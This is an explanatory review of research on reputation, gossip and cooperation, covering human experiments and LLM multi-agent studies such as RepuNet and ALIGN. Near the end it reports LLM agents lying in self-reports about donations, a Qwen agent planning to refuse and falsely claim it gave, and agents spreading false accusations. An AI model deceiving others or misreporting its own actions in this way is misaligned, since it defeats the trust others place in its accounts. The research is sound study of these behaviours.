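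A public record doesn't always increase cooperation. In *Reputation Effects in Social Networks Do Not Promote Cooperation*, Corten, Rosenkranz and colleagues (2016) had 156 people play repeated two-person Prisoner's Dilemmas in groups of six. Some participants saw only the results of their own games, while others saw the results of every game in the group. The extra information did not increase cooperation. One possible reason is that these repeated games already allowed direct reciprocity, so players had less need to rely on reputation. The price of information may matter too, since *Know Thy Neighbor* found that costly information about others can hurt cooperation even in networks where people can change partners.

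### A visible sign-up sheet

Laboratory games involve small sums and strangers. For *Powering up with indirect reciprocity in a large-scale field experiment*, Yoeli, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) instead worked with a Californian electricity company that wanted to prevent blackouts. Residents who joined its programme let the company turn down their air conditioning when demand was unusually high. Joining contributes to a public good, since everybody on the grid benefits and only the volunteers are inconvenienced. Ren and colleagues later recreated the programme with LLM agents.

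The company sent letters to residents of 15 homeowners' associations and put sign-up sheets in shared areas, usually by the mailboxes. Some sheets asked for a name and unit number, others only for a code that the neighbours could not identify. Among the 1,408 residents in the main comparison, 3.0 percent signed up by code and 8.8 percent by name. Visibility mattered most where neighbours were likely to meet and stay:

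| Signed up | By code | By name |
|---|---|---|
| Apartment buildings | 4.8% | 11.4% |
| Houses | 2.4% | 3.8% |
| Owners | 2.4% | 9.9% |
| Renters | 4.5% | 5.9% |

The differences for houses and renters were not statistically significant. Visibility had over four times the effect of the $25 the company had previously offered for joining, according to the article's abstract, but over seven times according to the main text.

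Another 1,005 residents got letters that did not present the programme as a public good. Their sign-up rates were 6.1 percent by code and 8.6 percent by name, which was not a significant difference. Yoeli and colleagues take this as evidence that visibility increases participation only when people regard an act as a contribution. But the rate of sign-up by name was almost the same with or without the public-good wording. The gap was smaller without it because more people signed up by code, and a concern for reputation does not explain that increase.

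The sign-up figures also don't show whether neighbours treated the volunteers any better afterwards. The review *Helping in humans and other animals* points out that concern for one's reputation is not the same as indirect reciprocity, which requires others to reward a good reputation. Van Apeldoorn and Schram (2016) found some evidence of such rewards in *Indirect Reciprocity; A Field Experiment*. On a website where members do each other free services, they created several profiles that differed only in their history of services given, and sent out requests from them. Members were more likely to grant a request from a profile with a history of helping.

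The tripling in California was unusually large. *Does observability affect prosociality?* pools many experiments and finds that being observed makes people slightly more helpful, though the effect varies considerably with the circumstances.

### Visible harvests from a common pool

The results are worse in experiments where people harvest a common resource and the only change is that everyone can see who took what. In *Subject-specific Performance Information can worsen the Tragedy of the Commons*, Villena and Zecchetto (2011) put 48 Chilean students in six groups of eight. Each round, every student divided 30 tokens between a private investment with a fixed return and a common pool, where tokens represented harvesting effort and each earned less as the group put in more. Students in three groups saw only their group's total effort and their own results. Students in the other three also saw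 what each member had put in and earned.

The pool paid everyone the same return per token, so as long as it paid more than the private investment, whoever put in the most earned the most. Villena and Zecchetto predicted that students who could see this would copy the top earner. With eight users, total effort at the Nash equilibrium is already about 1.8 times the level that is best for the group, which leaves the group about 40 percent of the possible gain from the pool. If everyone keeps copying the top earner, effort rises to twice the best level and the gain disappears. The individual figures did make overuse worse, as the article's title indicates. However, six groups is a small sample, and the pool was restored every round, so no group could exhaust it.

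*Public disclosure of players' conduct and Common Resources Harvesting* reports a similar result from a common-pool game in a Nairobi slum. Cooperation fell further over time when players could see individual conduct. Those who had taken less than the group's average reacted by taking more, especially when they could see what the others had earned. Those who had taken more than average did not cut back enough to compensate. Restrained players could thus see that others were exploiting them, but they could not punish the offenders.

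Conversation can change the effect of information about other people's actions. In *The Role of Information in Governing the Commons*, Janssen (2013) had participants share a resource that they could deplete. In the first round, those who knew more about each other's actions depleted it faster. But once participants could communicate, the groups with less information had more trouble developing effective arrangements. GovSim's agents can see each other's catches from the lake and talk, so they are in the more favourable of these situations.

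It may also matter who releases the information. Dubois, Farolfi and colleagues (2020), in *Contrasting effects of information sharing on common-pool resource extraction behavior*, compared a mandatory information-sharing system with two voluntary ones and found that a voluntary system could lead to lower average extraction.

The helping game in the German experiment let students respond to a selfish member without becoming selfish themselves, an option the Nairobi players lacked. A natural next experiment would be to add a similar game to a common pool.

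### What LLM agents may lack

The laboratory designs are easy to copy in software because they consist of pseudonyms, records and payoffs. The German students were anonymous, so shame in front of people they knew probably had little effect on their choices. An LLM agent has the same reason to pay as the students did if it can work out that it will lose a gift later by skipping a payment now.

The students refused to help people who had failed to contribute, without being told to, and seem to have expected others to do the same. This shared norm mattered because a donation game also has an equilibrium in which nobody helps anybody. An LLM may have learned the norm from human writing, but an agent told to maximise its own payoff may not follow it, or may not trust others to.

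The Californian result is harder to apply to LLM agents. The residents would go on living beside people who could read the sign-up sheet, and embarrassment or pride may have motivated them more than any favour they expected in return. If LLM agents also sign up more readily in public, they may only be imitating what people do in that situation.

People also keep their identities. Owners responded to the visible sheet much more than renters did, and students contributed less under a name they would not keep. An agent's operator can easily give it a new name, which would let it escape a bad record unless the system prevents this.

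LLM agents may have an advantage over people. People may ignore the reasons for a refusal because tracing them takes too much memory and information. If so, software can give agents the whole history or mark each refusal as justified or unjustified.

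## RepuNet: agents that rate each other and choose partners

In most of the experiments with people, participants saw a record of past conduct on a screen. In RepuNet, LLM agents instead write their own opinions of one another, pass some of them on as gossip, and decide whom to deal with again. Ren and colleagues first described the system in May 2025 and presented it at AAMAS 2026, a conference on multi-agent systems. In three games, most agents cooperated when they used RepuNet, and few did without it.

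None of the games had a stock that could run out. The experiments also don't show whether the agents cooperated more because they stood to lose partners or because the system kept asking them to think about their reputation.

### What an agent writes down

Each agent keeps its own file of reputations, and there is no central list. Each entry lists the agent being rated, the scenario, its role in that scenario, a judgement in ordinary language, and a score from −1 to 1. Entries include the scenario and role because an agent can be good in one capacity and bad in another.

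To produce a score, the model divides a total of 1 among five levels, from "very bad" to "very good". It might give 0.2 to "neutral", 0.5 to "good" and 0.3 to "very good". If the five levels counted as −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, the score would be 0.55.

The prompt lists traits to judge by, including trustworthiness (reliability and honesty), pro-sociality (an inclination to help and cooperate) and competence. The model decides what each act shows about these traits, without a fixed assessment rule such as image scoring or stern judging. It may judge similar acts differently on different occasions.

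Besides a "peer-reputation", which is its opinion of another agent, each agent writes a "self-reputation", which is its idea of how the others see it. The agent bases its self-reputation on its own character description, its latest encounter and its previous self-reputation, but not on anything the others have written. It could therefore think itself well regarded while everyone else avoids it.

### One defection from start to finish

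Suppose that partway through a Prisoner's Dilemma, Liam O'Connor, a self-interested agent, meets Emma Dubois, an altruistic one, for the first time. She cooperates and he defects, so he gets 5 points and she gets none.

Emma now writes an entry on Liam. She might call him exploitative and put most of the weight on "bad" and "very bad". Both agents also revise their self-reputations, so Liam rates his own trustworthiness and pro-sociality just after cheating someone.

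Next, each agent decides whether to form a tie with the other. Ties run in one direction, so a tie from Emma to Liam means only that Emma is willing to deal with Liam again. Emma presumably declines to form one. Liam may well want a tie to Emma, since dealing with her has just earned him 5 points. If they already had ties from an earlier meeting, each would decide whether to keep theirs.

Emma then decides whether to gossip about what happened. The prompt's wording slightly favors gossip, describing it as potentially "effective and constructive" when shared with a friend. If she decides to gossip, she looks through her file and chooses a listener from her network, say Juan Carlos Reyes.

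Juan Carlos summarises what Emma told him and rates it on a five-point scale from "very uncredible" to "very credible". The rating depends on his opinion of her and on how much of the gossip he heard earlier seemed unreliable. He stores the rating with the message, its source and its target, and decides whether to repeat the story to others. Then he writes or revises his own entry on Liam, giving more weight to gossip he finds credible. If he has a tie to Liam, he decides whether to cut it. If he has never met Liam, he can't form a tie from gossip alone, even if it is favourable.

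In later rounds, agents meet partly by chance and partly by choice. In the investment game, the two kinds of pairing were equally likely. Emma and Juan Carlos can avoid choosing Liam, but they may still meet him by chance. If they do, they can expect him to defect, based on their records, and can defect too.

Defecting gave Liam 2 points more than mutual cooperation would have. If everyone he met afterwards defected against him, he would get 1 point instead of 3 in every later round. Defecting would then be worthwhile only if his discount factor were below 0.5. The deterrent is weaker when fewer of his future partners have heard about him.

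The credibility rating may help with justified defections, which image scoring wrongly penalises. If Juan Carlos later defects against Liam because of Liam's record, only Liam will complain, and agents who think badly of Liam will discount what he says. But they will also discount the complaints of an honest victim who has a bad reputation. Because each RepuNet agent keeps its own record of the others' reputations, agents can also disagree about them, and such disagreements made most assessment rules fail in the simulations by Hilbe and colleagues. None of the three scenarios included agents instructed to spread false gossip.

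RepuNet takes a lot of computation. In each encounter, each agent must write an opinion of the other, revise its self-reputation, decide on its tie to the other and decide whether to gossip. With 20 agents in ten pairs, that is 80 model calls per round, not counting game moves or the handling of any gossip.

### The three scenarios

Each scenario had 20 agents, ten self-interested and ten altruistic, who began without any ties. In the main experiments, Ren and colleagues ran all the agents on GPT-4o mini, a small model, to save computation. They ran each scenario five times, ending each run once cooperation had levelled off.

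The comparison agents ran without RepuNet. They had the same characters, a memory and a network of contacts, but they didn't rate one another, write reputations or gossip.

The first scenario was the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs given at the start.

The second scenario was a public-goods problem modelled on the Californian electricity programme. The agents talked in pairs and could decide every five rounds whether to participate. The article gives no numerical payoffs for this scenario. In their descriptions, the self-interested agents put their own comfort first and are reluctant to make sacrifices, and a few of the altruists are interested in signing up.

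The third scenario was an investment game between an investor and a trustee. The trustee proposes how to divide the proceeds, and the investor accepts or refuses. If the investor accepts, it chooses how much to invest, the money doubles, and the trustee either divides it as agreed or breaks the agreement. For example, if the investor puts in 5 units and the agreement gives it 7 of the resulting 10, an honest trustee keeps 3 and a dishonest one can keep all 10. In this scenario, the self-interested agents' descriptions also say that their traits always let them accumulate a large amount of money.

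### The results

Besides the full system and the version without any of it, Ren and colleagues tested two partial versions. One had reputations but no gossip, and the other had gossip but no reputations. The figures are the shares of cooperative choices, participating agents and successful investments, averaged over the last five rounds of the five runs:

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
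|---|---|---|---|
| **Full RepuNet** | 0.93 (±0.04) | 0.85 (±0.03) | 0.98 (±0.02) |
| **Without gossip** | 0.90 (±0.04) | 0.81 (±0.04) | 0.96 (±0.01) |
| **Without reputation** | 0.46 (±0.21) | 0.29 (±0.07) | 0.26 (±0.34) |
| **Without RepuNet** | 0.09 (±0.07) | 0.19 (±0.06) | 0.17 (±0.08) |

The difference between the first row and the last is far too large to be chance, and it doesn't depend on one model. RepuNet raised cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma from 10 to 95 percent on Qwen3 plus and from 25 to 95 percent on Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the experiments did not mix models within a group, and agents running on different models might judge the same act differently.

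The network of ties also changed as one would expect if agents were choosing partners by reputation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the energy scenario, cooperators with good reputations formed dense clusters and left defectors isolated. In the investment game, the clusters eventually included all the agents with good reputations. Without RepuNet, agents in the energy scenario formed ties indiscriminately, and in the investment game their loose clusters fell apart as trustees broke agreements. These descriptions come from snapshots of a single run of each scenario, so they don't show how regularly these patterns occur.

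The agents rarely spoke badly of each other. Ren and colleagues used a program to classify the gossip from the energy scenario as positive, neutral or negative, and about 90 percent was positive. In a typical message, an agent praised Isabella's view of the programme as "an empowering opportunity for our community". Agents whom others discussed more often tended to have better reputations, the opposite of the usual pattern among people.

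Ren and colleagues present this as a difference between LLM agents and humans. However, about 85 percent of the agents were participating by the end, so an accurate account of their conduct would be mostly favourable. LLMs also tend to be polite, and a classifier that responds to tone could miss a tactful warning. Examining only what the agents say about those who refuse to participate would better test whether they avoid criticism.

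If agents do avoid criticising others, gossip will be less useful as a warning. Where agents can choose their partners, praise can still help them find good ones. But agents that share a lake need to know who is over-fishing, and praise for restrained agents identifies the offender only indirectly.

### Why did the altruists defect?

In the Prisoner's Dilemma without RepuNet, only 9 percent of choices were cooperative, although half the agents' descriptions called them altruistic and cooperative. If both halves made the same number of choices, the agents described as altruistic cooperated at most 18 percent of the time.

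With RepuNet, the overall rate was 93 percent, so by the same reasoning the self-interested agents must have cooperated at least 86 percent of the time. Self-interested agents with RepuNet therefore cooperated far more than altruists without it. Whether agents used RepuNet seems to have mattered much more than the characters the experimenters assigned them.

The calculation is less certain if agents with bad reputations found fewer partners, since the overall rate could then have risen partly because defectors played less. The energy scenario avoids this problem because its participation rate covers all the agents. With RepuNet, an average of 17 of the 20 agents participated, so at least seven of the ten self-interested agents must have done so. Without RepuNet, the average was 3.8, so most of the altruists must have stayed out, even though their descriptions emphasise willingness to make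 sacrifices for the community.

Retaliation may explain the altruists' defections in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Ren and colleagues cite earlier research in which LLM agents often defected permanently after a single betrayal. If pairing is random, an altruist has a 53 percent chance of meeting a self-interested agent in the first round and a 98 percent chance of meeting at least one within five rounds. If the altruist then starts defecting against everyone, its next partners may do the same, much as in Kandori's model of contagion. Records of individual agents could prevent this by letting agents retaliate only against those that deserve it.

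Retaliation can explain why altruists stop cooperating and why they might continue when they can tell their partners apart. It doesn't explain why agents with selfish characters cooperated so often with RepuNet. It also doesn't fit the energy scenario very well, because a neighbour who stays out of the programme hasn't cheated anyone in particular.

Because the mixture of characters included altruists, it is also unclear whether RepuNet would work without them. Zhu and colleagues left altruists out of their own tests of gossip.

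### How much did it matter that reputations spread?

Removing gossip lowered cooperation by only two to four percentage points. Differences this small could be due to chance, given the variation between runs, although all three were in the same direction.

Without gossip, an agent's opinions stay in its own file. Emma knows that Liam cheated her, but Juan Carlos can't find out until he meets Liam himself. A reputation system is supposed to spread judgements, so this version is closer to direct reciprocity with written notes than to a reputation system. It still achieved nearly everything that the full system did.

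Gossip may have added little because the agents met so often. In the original version of the study, the investment game lasted 100 rounds and the energy scenario lasted 200. With random pairing among 20 agents, any two would meet about five times in 100 rounds and about ten times in 200. By the last few rounds, an agent would have dealt with nearly all the others and would have little need for their opinions. Gossip would probably matter more in a larger group, or in one where strangers keep arriving.

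Ren and colleagues write that cooperation fell below 20 percent when they removed either the reputation mechanism or the whole of RepuNet. Their table supports this only for the removal of the whole system. In the version that kept gossip but had no written reputations, the cooperation rates were 46, 29 and 26 percent.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the cooperation rate was 46 percent with gossip alone, compared with 9 percent without RepuNet. That 37-point rise is substantial, even allowing for the large differences between runs. Gossip and written reputations may therefore partly substitute for each other, with gossip helping agents that have no records of their own and adding little for those that do.

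The 26 percent figure for the investment game is not very informative by itself. If the ± figures are standard deviations across the five runs, at least one run must have ended with more than 60 percent of investments succeeding. Some groups probably established cooperation while others lost it. Five runs are too few to estimate how often each outcome would happen.

### Incentives and prompts

An incentive leads an agent to cooperate because the agent expects that defecting would drive away partners or provoke defections in return. But RepuNet also changes what the model reads and writes between rounds, repeatedly requiring it to assess itself and others on traits that include an inclination to cooperate. This could make a language model more cooperative even if no agent ever acted on the assessments.

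Ren and colleagues seem to have intended some effect of this kind, since they introduced self-reputation to help agents "maintain appropriate behaviors". A self-interested agent that has just written that the others see it as unreliable may cooperate in the next round, whether or not that would earn it more points, because the text suggests a character who wants to improve.

The energy scenario gives the best reason to suspect such an effect. An agent that stays out of the programme may lose ties, but ties in this scenario only bring conversations with other agents. Even if isolated, the agent keeps its comfort and benefits from a more reliable electricity supply if the others participate, so a self-interested agent that cares mainly about convenience has little to lose by staying out. Yet at least seven of the ten agents of this kind participated. Perhaps they valued company or approval,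 as the Californian residents may have done, but their descriptions mention neither. Conversation alone can't explain the result, because agents without RepuNet also talked to many others.

None of the four conditions separates the effect of the incentive from the effect of the prompting. When Ren and colleagues removed reputations, they removed both the agents' self-assessments and their records of other agents, so agents could no longer use those records to choose partners. When they removed gossip, agents kept both their self-assessments and their private records.

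The strong correlation between an agent's conduct and its reputation doesn't establish that the ratings caused the conduct either. The prompts tell agents to judge one another partly by their willingness to cooperate, so we would expect a correlation if the models followed their instructions. The correlation does confirm that the ratings reflect conduct, which is necessary for an incentive to work.

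Ren and colleagues also argue that their findings don't depend on a particular wording, because the results were similar in three scenarios with different task descriptions. But they used similar reputation prompts in all three. Testing the wording would require changing the traits that agents rate, for example by asking them to rate each other only on competence.

Two further experiments could distinguish the two explanations. In the first, agents would write the same assessments but would be paired at random and know that their next partner could not identify them. If they still cooperated, the prompting would have to be the cause. In the second, agents would keep records of others and choose partners as before, but would not write self-reputations. If the incentive is what matters, they should still cooperate once they know that others keep records. Semmann and his colleagues made a comparison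 of the first kind with their students, who played under one name that others could trace and another that they could not.

An operator who controls all the agents may not care which explanation is right, since 93 percent cooperation is useful either way. It matters more when the agents have different owners, because an owner who wants its agent to exploit the others can remove the self-assessment from the agent's instructions. The agent would then lose any cooperative inclination the prompting had produced, but it would still face other agents that remember what it did.

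### RepuNet and a shared stock

The first version of the article had "tragedy of the commons" in its title and covered only the energy and investment scenarios. The version presented in 2026 added the Prisoner's Dilemma and uses the term "cooperation collapse" instead. The new term fits the experiments better, since none of them involves a common-pool resource. Ren and colleagues cite the over-fishing in GovSim as an example of the problem they want to solve, but they did not test RepuNet in GovSim.

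The time RepuNet takes to build reputations would be a problem on GovSim's lake. RepuNet begins with no ties and no reputations, and agents in the investment game came to honour their agreements only gradually. A group can recover from a slow start when every round begins afresh. On the lake, however, five agents who take 20 tons each catch all the fish in the first month, before anyone has a record, and the fish never return. RepuNet would need to make the agents more restrained from the beginning, or start with records from earlier dealings.

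The agents would also have to judge catches correctly, which is harder than recognising a defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent that overlooked the size of the stock could give a bad reputation to someone who was fishing responsibly, or a good one to someone who wasn't.

Cutting ties would not stop an over-fisher from fishing, so the penalty would have to come from other dealings, such as the investment game. RepuNet already has most of what this would require, including records and a choice of partners. But each reputation applies to a particular scenario and role, so an agent could have a terrible reputation as a fisher and an excellent one as a trustee. The designers would have to let agents consult the fishing record before deciding whether to invest.

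## Gossip and public records among self-interested agents

Half of RepuNet's agents had altruistic characters, so its results don't show whether reputation works when nobody tells any agent to be kind. Two other teams tested this, mainly with the donation game, and told every agent to get as much as it could for itself. The game has no stock that can run out. A donor can refuse one particular recipient, which makes this one of the easiest settings for reputation to work in.

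### A donation game over ten generations

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had groups of twelve agents play twelve rounds. Each agent started with 10 units. In every round, the software paired the agents at random, and one agent in each pair could give the other any share of its units. The recipient got twice what the donor gave. Agents alternated between the two roles and never met the same partner twice, which ruled out direct reciprocity.

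Before playing, each agent wrote its strategy in one sentence. After the last round, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores and wrote their own before the game started again. This ran for ten generations, as a simplified model of how companies and users replace agents that do badly.

A donor paired with A saw what share of its units A had given to another agent, B, in the previous round. It also saw what B had given to C in the round before that, and what C had given one round earlier. The software supplied these records, so agents could not lie about them. Because the records included B's conduct, the donor could tell whether A had been stingy to a generous agent or to a mean one. The standing rule requires this information, but image scoring does not use it.

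All agents in a run used the same model, and each of three models had five runs. Only the groups using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet grew richer over the generations on average. Several groups using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash improved for a while and then crashed. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, wealth declined in all five runs. One first-generation GPT-4o agent planned to start by giving 20 percent, and one from the tenth generation planned to start with 6 percent. Two Claude agents from the same generations planned to start with 40 and 62 percent, respectively.

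Because gifts double, small differences in generosity lead to large differences in wealth. If every agent always gave half its units, the average after twelve rounds would be about 394 units. At 60 percent it would be about 931, and at 100 percent, 30,720. Comparing the groups by average wealth, as Vallinder and Hughes do, therefore exaggerates the differences in how the agents behaved.

Two of the five Claude runs failed as well. Their first-generation agents gave 44 and 47 percent on average, while those in the three successful runs gave 50, 53 and 54 percent. Groups that start below some threshold of generosity may be bound to end in mutual defection. But even if starting generosity had no effect, there would be a one in ten chance that the two failures were the two least generous groups.

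It is also uncertain whether selection caused the trend. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Claude may tend to make any strategy it rewrites more generous, whether or not generous agents do better. To rule this out, Vallinder and Hughes would have had to compare new agents against a fixed population. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) addresses the same problem in a different setting by adding a condition without selection.

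In a variant of the game, donors could also spend some of their units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Gemini agents did so in 14 percent of encounters and ended up much poorer. Claude agents ended up richer than without this option, although they used it in only 0.06 percent of encounters, or about four times across all five runs. The threat may have been enough to make them donate more, or these groups may have started with more generous strategies.

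When donors saw only the recipient's latest gift instead of a longer chain, cooperation grew less among Claude agents, and Gemini's modest gains disappeared. The longer chain may have helped donors excuse justified refusals, and may also have helped just by showing them more of what the others were doing.

Zhu and colleagues later objected that cooperation is not an equilibrium in a game with a fixed number of rounds, so selfish agents had no reason to cooperate. This objection does not fully apply, because the agents did not know how many rounds there would be. One Claude agent planned to give more in the final 14 percent of rounds but could not know when those began. The selection rule gave agents a stronger reason to defect. The instructions said the best-performing half would survive, and every gift made a competitor richer.

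Zhu and colleagues also object that the software gave donors access to interactions they had not seen. Agents with different owners may have nobody they trust to run such software. ALIGN, the system Zhu and colleagues presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, relies instead on what the agents tell each other.

### How ALIGN's agents gossip

ALIGN stands for Agentic Linguistic Gossip Network. Each agent has an action module, which decides what to do, and a gossip module, which writes about what other agents did. Both consist of prompts to the same language model.

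Suppose John is the donor and Kate the recipient. The action module gives John's model the rules, his past encounters and a log of all the messages that agents have posted so far. It also states that nobody else will see his choice, but that Kate will publish a message about it for all future agents to read. The model chooses whether to donate and writes a short justification. Kate's gossip module then gives her model a description of what John did and prompts it to choose a tone (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and write a public message of up to 150 words. Both agents also write a reflection, which is added to their private memories.

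The instructions describe every agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational. Zhu and colleagues point out that this objective does not mention cooperation or reputation, but other parts of the prompts nearly recommend tracking reputations. Recipients read that they can use the log to judge whether a donor is trustworthy. In the main runs, the prompts also explained how to check whether a strategy is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The experiments therefore test whether selfish agents will use a reputation system that someone has explained to them, which is easier than inventing one.

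### Cooperation with and without gossip

Nine agents played the donation game. Each gift took 1 point from the donor and gave the recipient 5. The discount factor was 0.99. Each pair met once, for a total of 36 encounters, and each agent was the donor in four of them. In the standard version, the agents read that the game would continue indefinitely, though the experimenters stopped it after the 36 encounters. In another version, the agents knew from the start that it would end there.

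Zhu and colleagues ran each condition five times with eight models. They classed half of these as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and half as chat models, which answer more directly. These are the average shares of encounters in which the donor gave:

| Model | Type | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, no equilibrium hints | Gossip, known last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
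| **DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat** | chat | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| **GPT-4o Mini** | chat | 0.36 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite** | chat | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| **LLaMA 4 Maverick** | chat | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| **Kimi-K2-Instruct** | reasoning | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| **DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner** | reasoning | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| **Qwen3-235B-Instruct** | reasoning | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
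| **o4-mini** | reasoning | 0.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

Gossip increased giving with all eight models. Without it, agents using six of the models gave nothing. The agents had the same objective, action module and instructions in both conditions, so a selfish or kind character cannot explain the change, and chance is an unlikely explanation.

Results differ widely between runs of the same model, which the averages don't show. For Qwen3-235B-Instruct with gossip, the standard error is 0.24, about as large as it can be with five runs, so nearly every donor must have given in some runs and hardly any in others. This is consistent with the theory, in which universal giving and universal refusal are both equilibria. A group's first few encounters may determine which one it reaches.

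Zhu and colleagues conclude that the explanation of equilibria in the prompt was not critical. This holds for the models that cooperated most, but Kimi-K2-Instruct gave less without the explanation. The drop was much larger in a second game, a Prisoner's Dilemma in which five agents each met once, with gossip after every encounter. Kimi cooperated 70 percent of the time with the explanation and 14 percent without it. LLaMA 4 Maverick rarely cooperated in either case, at 17 percent with the explanation and 0 percent without it.

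Six models gave nothing or almost nothing when they knew which round would be the last, as theory predicts, even though gossip continued. GPT-4o Mini still gave nearly every time, and LLaMA 4 Maverick gave about half the time. Designers who rely on gossip should therefore avoid announcing when a group of agents will stop interacting.

### Does patience matter?

With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5, a selfish agent should give only if its discount factor is at least 0.2. Zhu and colleagues tested one value below this threshold and two above it:

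| Share of donors who gave | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat** | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| **GPT-4o Mini** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite** | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| **LLaMA 4 Maverick** | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| **Kimi-K2-Instruct** | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| **DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner** | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| **Qwen3-235B-Instruct** | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| **o4-mini** | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

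o4-mini comes closest to the theory, with a jump from 1 to 97 percent between 0.1 and 0.5. GPT-4o Mini gave every time at 0.1, when giving was a clear loss. Tewolde and colleagues varied the continuation probability instead and did not find that cooperation rose with it.

The justifications suggest that some models did the relevant arithmetic. At a discount factor of 0.5, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner valued cooperating at about 2 and defecting at about −0.333. The grim-trigger formula gives exactly 2 and 0. The model still made the right decision, but its mistake was to use the value an agent would get if it defected once and then kept donating even though nobody would help it again. Models do not always act for the reasons they write down, but these reasons are more believable because the decisions changed with the discount factor.

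### An investment game and a market

Zhu and colleagues also tested gossip in two settings closer to commerce. In one, a version of the investment game, the money an investor sent tripled, and the partner decided how much to return. Afterwards each wrote a message about the other. Without gossip, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner invested nothing. With gossip, it invested 70 percent of its resources on average, and partners returned 47 percent of the tripled sum, or about 1.4 units for each unit invested. o4-mini's investment rose from 0 to 32 percent with gossip. Kimi-K2-Instruct invested nothing in either condition, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite invested nothing with gossip.

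The market had six sellers and six buyers. A seller chose between high and low quality. A buyer could buy a customised product, buy a standardised one or refuse, and then post a review. If a sale took place, the payoffs were as follows, with the seller's first:

| | Customised | Standardised |
|---|---|---|
| **High quality** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Low quality** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Low quality always earns the seller 1 more than high quality, and a buyer who expects it should choose the standardised product. Both then get 1 instead of the 2 and 3 they could have had. With DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner, reviews raised the share of high-quality products from 11 to 99 percent and the share of customised purchases from 8 to 95 percent.

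Reviews did not always benefit the sellers. With Kimi-K2-Instruct, sellers' average payoff fell from 1.05 to 0.76 when reviews were added, while buyers' doubled. Sellers offered high quality 99 percent of the time, but buyers bought the customised product only 38 percent of the time. Although o4-mini had followed incentives closely in the donation game, its sellers offered high quality 82 percent of the time even without reviews, when doing so could not earn them anything.

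In all four tests, agents dealt with one partner at a time, so none was a public-goods game or a common-pool game.

### Defectors and liars

Zhu and colleagues next added an agent that always refused to donate and never gossiped. The other agents gave it less and less as it met more of them. Because no pair met twice, donors must have relied on what the agents it had already refused had posted.

This requires agents to criticise, which RepuNet's agents seldom did. ALIGN's agents did criticise defectors, perhaps because three of the five tones offered in the prompt were negative. In the donation game, reasoning models mostly criticised refusals to donate, while chat models mostly stayed neutral. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only 43 percent of the reasoning models' messages about defections and 38 percent of the chat models' had a negative tone.

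Some messages were false even though nobody had told the agents to lie. A Gemini agent thanked a donor for cooperating when the donor had just refused, and a Qwen agent condemned a donor who had just given to it. Selfish recipients had no incentive to tell the truth, but cooperation persisted in the main runs, presumably because most messages were accurate.

Deliberate deception is harder to withstand. In another test, two agents always defected, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the two liars. An honest agent that donates to a liar and then reads that it refused knows the accusation is false and can disregard the liar's other messages. Other agents can't check the accusation directly, but they can compare it with what the accused agent's other partners wrote. Lies would be harder to detect if liars were in the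 majority or could return under new names.

Self-reports did more damage. Zhu and colleagues let donors post their own accounts of what they had done, next to the recipients' messages:

| | Gave, main runs | Gave, with self-reports | Truthful self-reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat** | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| **GPT-4o Mini** | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite** | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
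| **LLaMA 4 Maverick** | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| **Kimi-K2-Instruct** | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| **DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Qwen3-235B-Instruct** | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| **o4-mini** | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

The article presents this as a sign of robustness, since five of the eight models still cooperated most of the time. But cooperation collapsed with the other three. LLaMA 4 Maverick's rate of truthful reports was exactly equal to its donation rate, as it would be if the model had lied about every refusal. One Qwen agent planned to refuse in the first round and claim that it had donated. It expected the recipient to contradict it, but thought later agents might not know whom to believe. This was a bad plan for an agent that would need help itself. Agents that followed it ended up with nothing, and they also made the game worse for everyone else in the group.

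A system can refuse to publish self-reports or clearly mark them as such. This is harder on an open network, where an agent can post what it likes about itself.

### Words or a single digit

To find out whether the wording of gossip matters, Zhu and colleagues replaced each message with a single digit, 0 or 1. In one version, nobody explained what the digits meant. In another, all the agents read that 1 meant a good report and 0 a warning.

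| | Digit, no explanation | Digit, explained | Full messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat** | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| **GPT-4o Mini** | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite** | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| **LLaMA 4 Maverick** | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| **Kimi-K2-Instruct** | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| **DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner** | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Qwen3-235B-Instruct** | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
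| **o4-mini** | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

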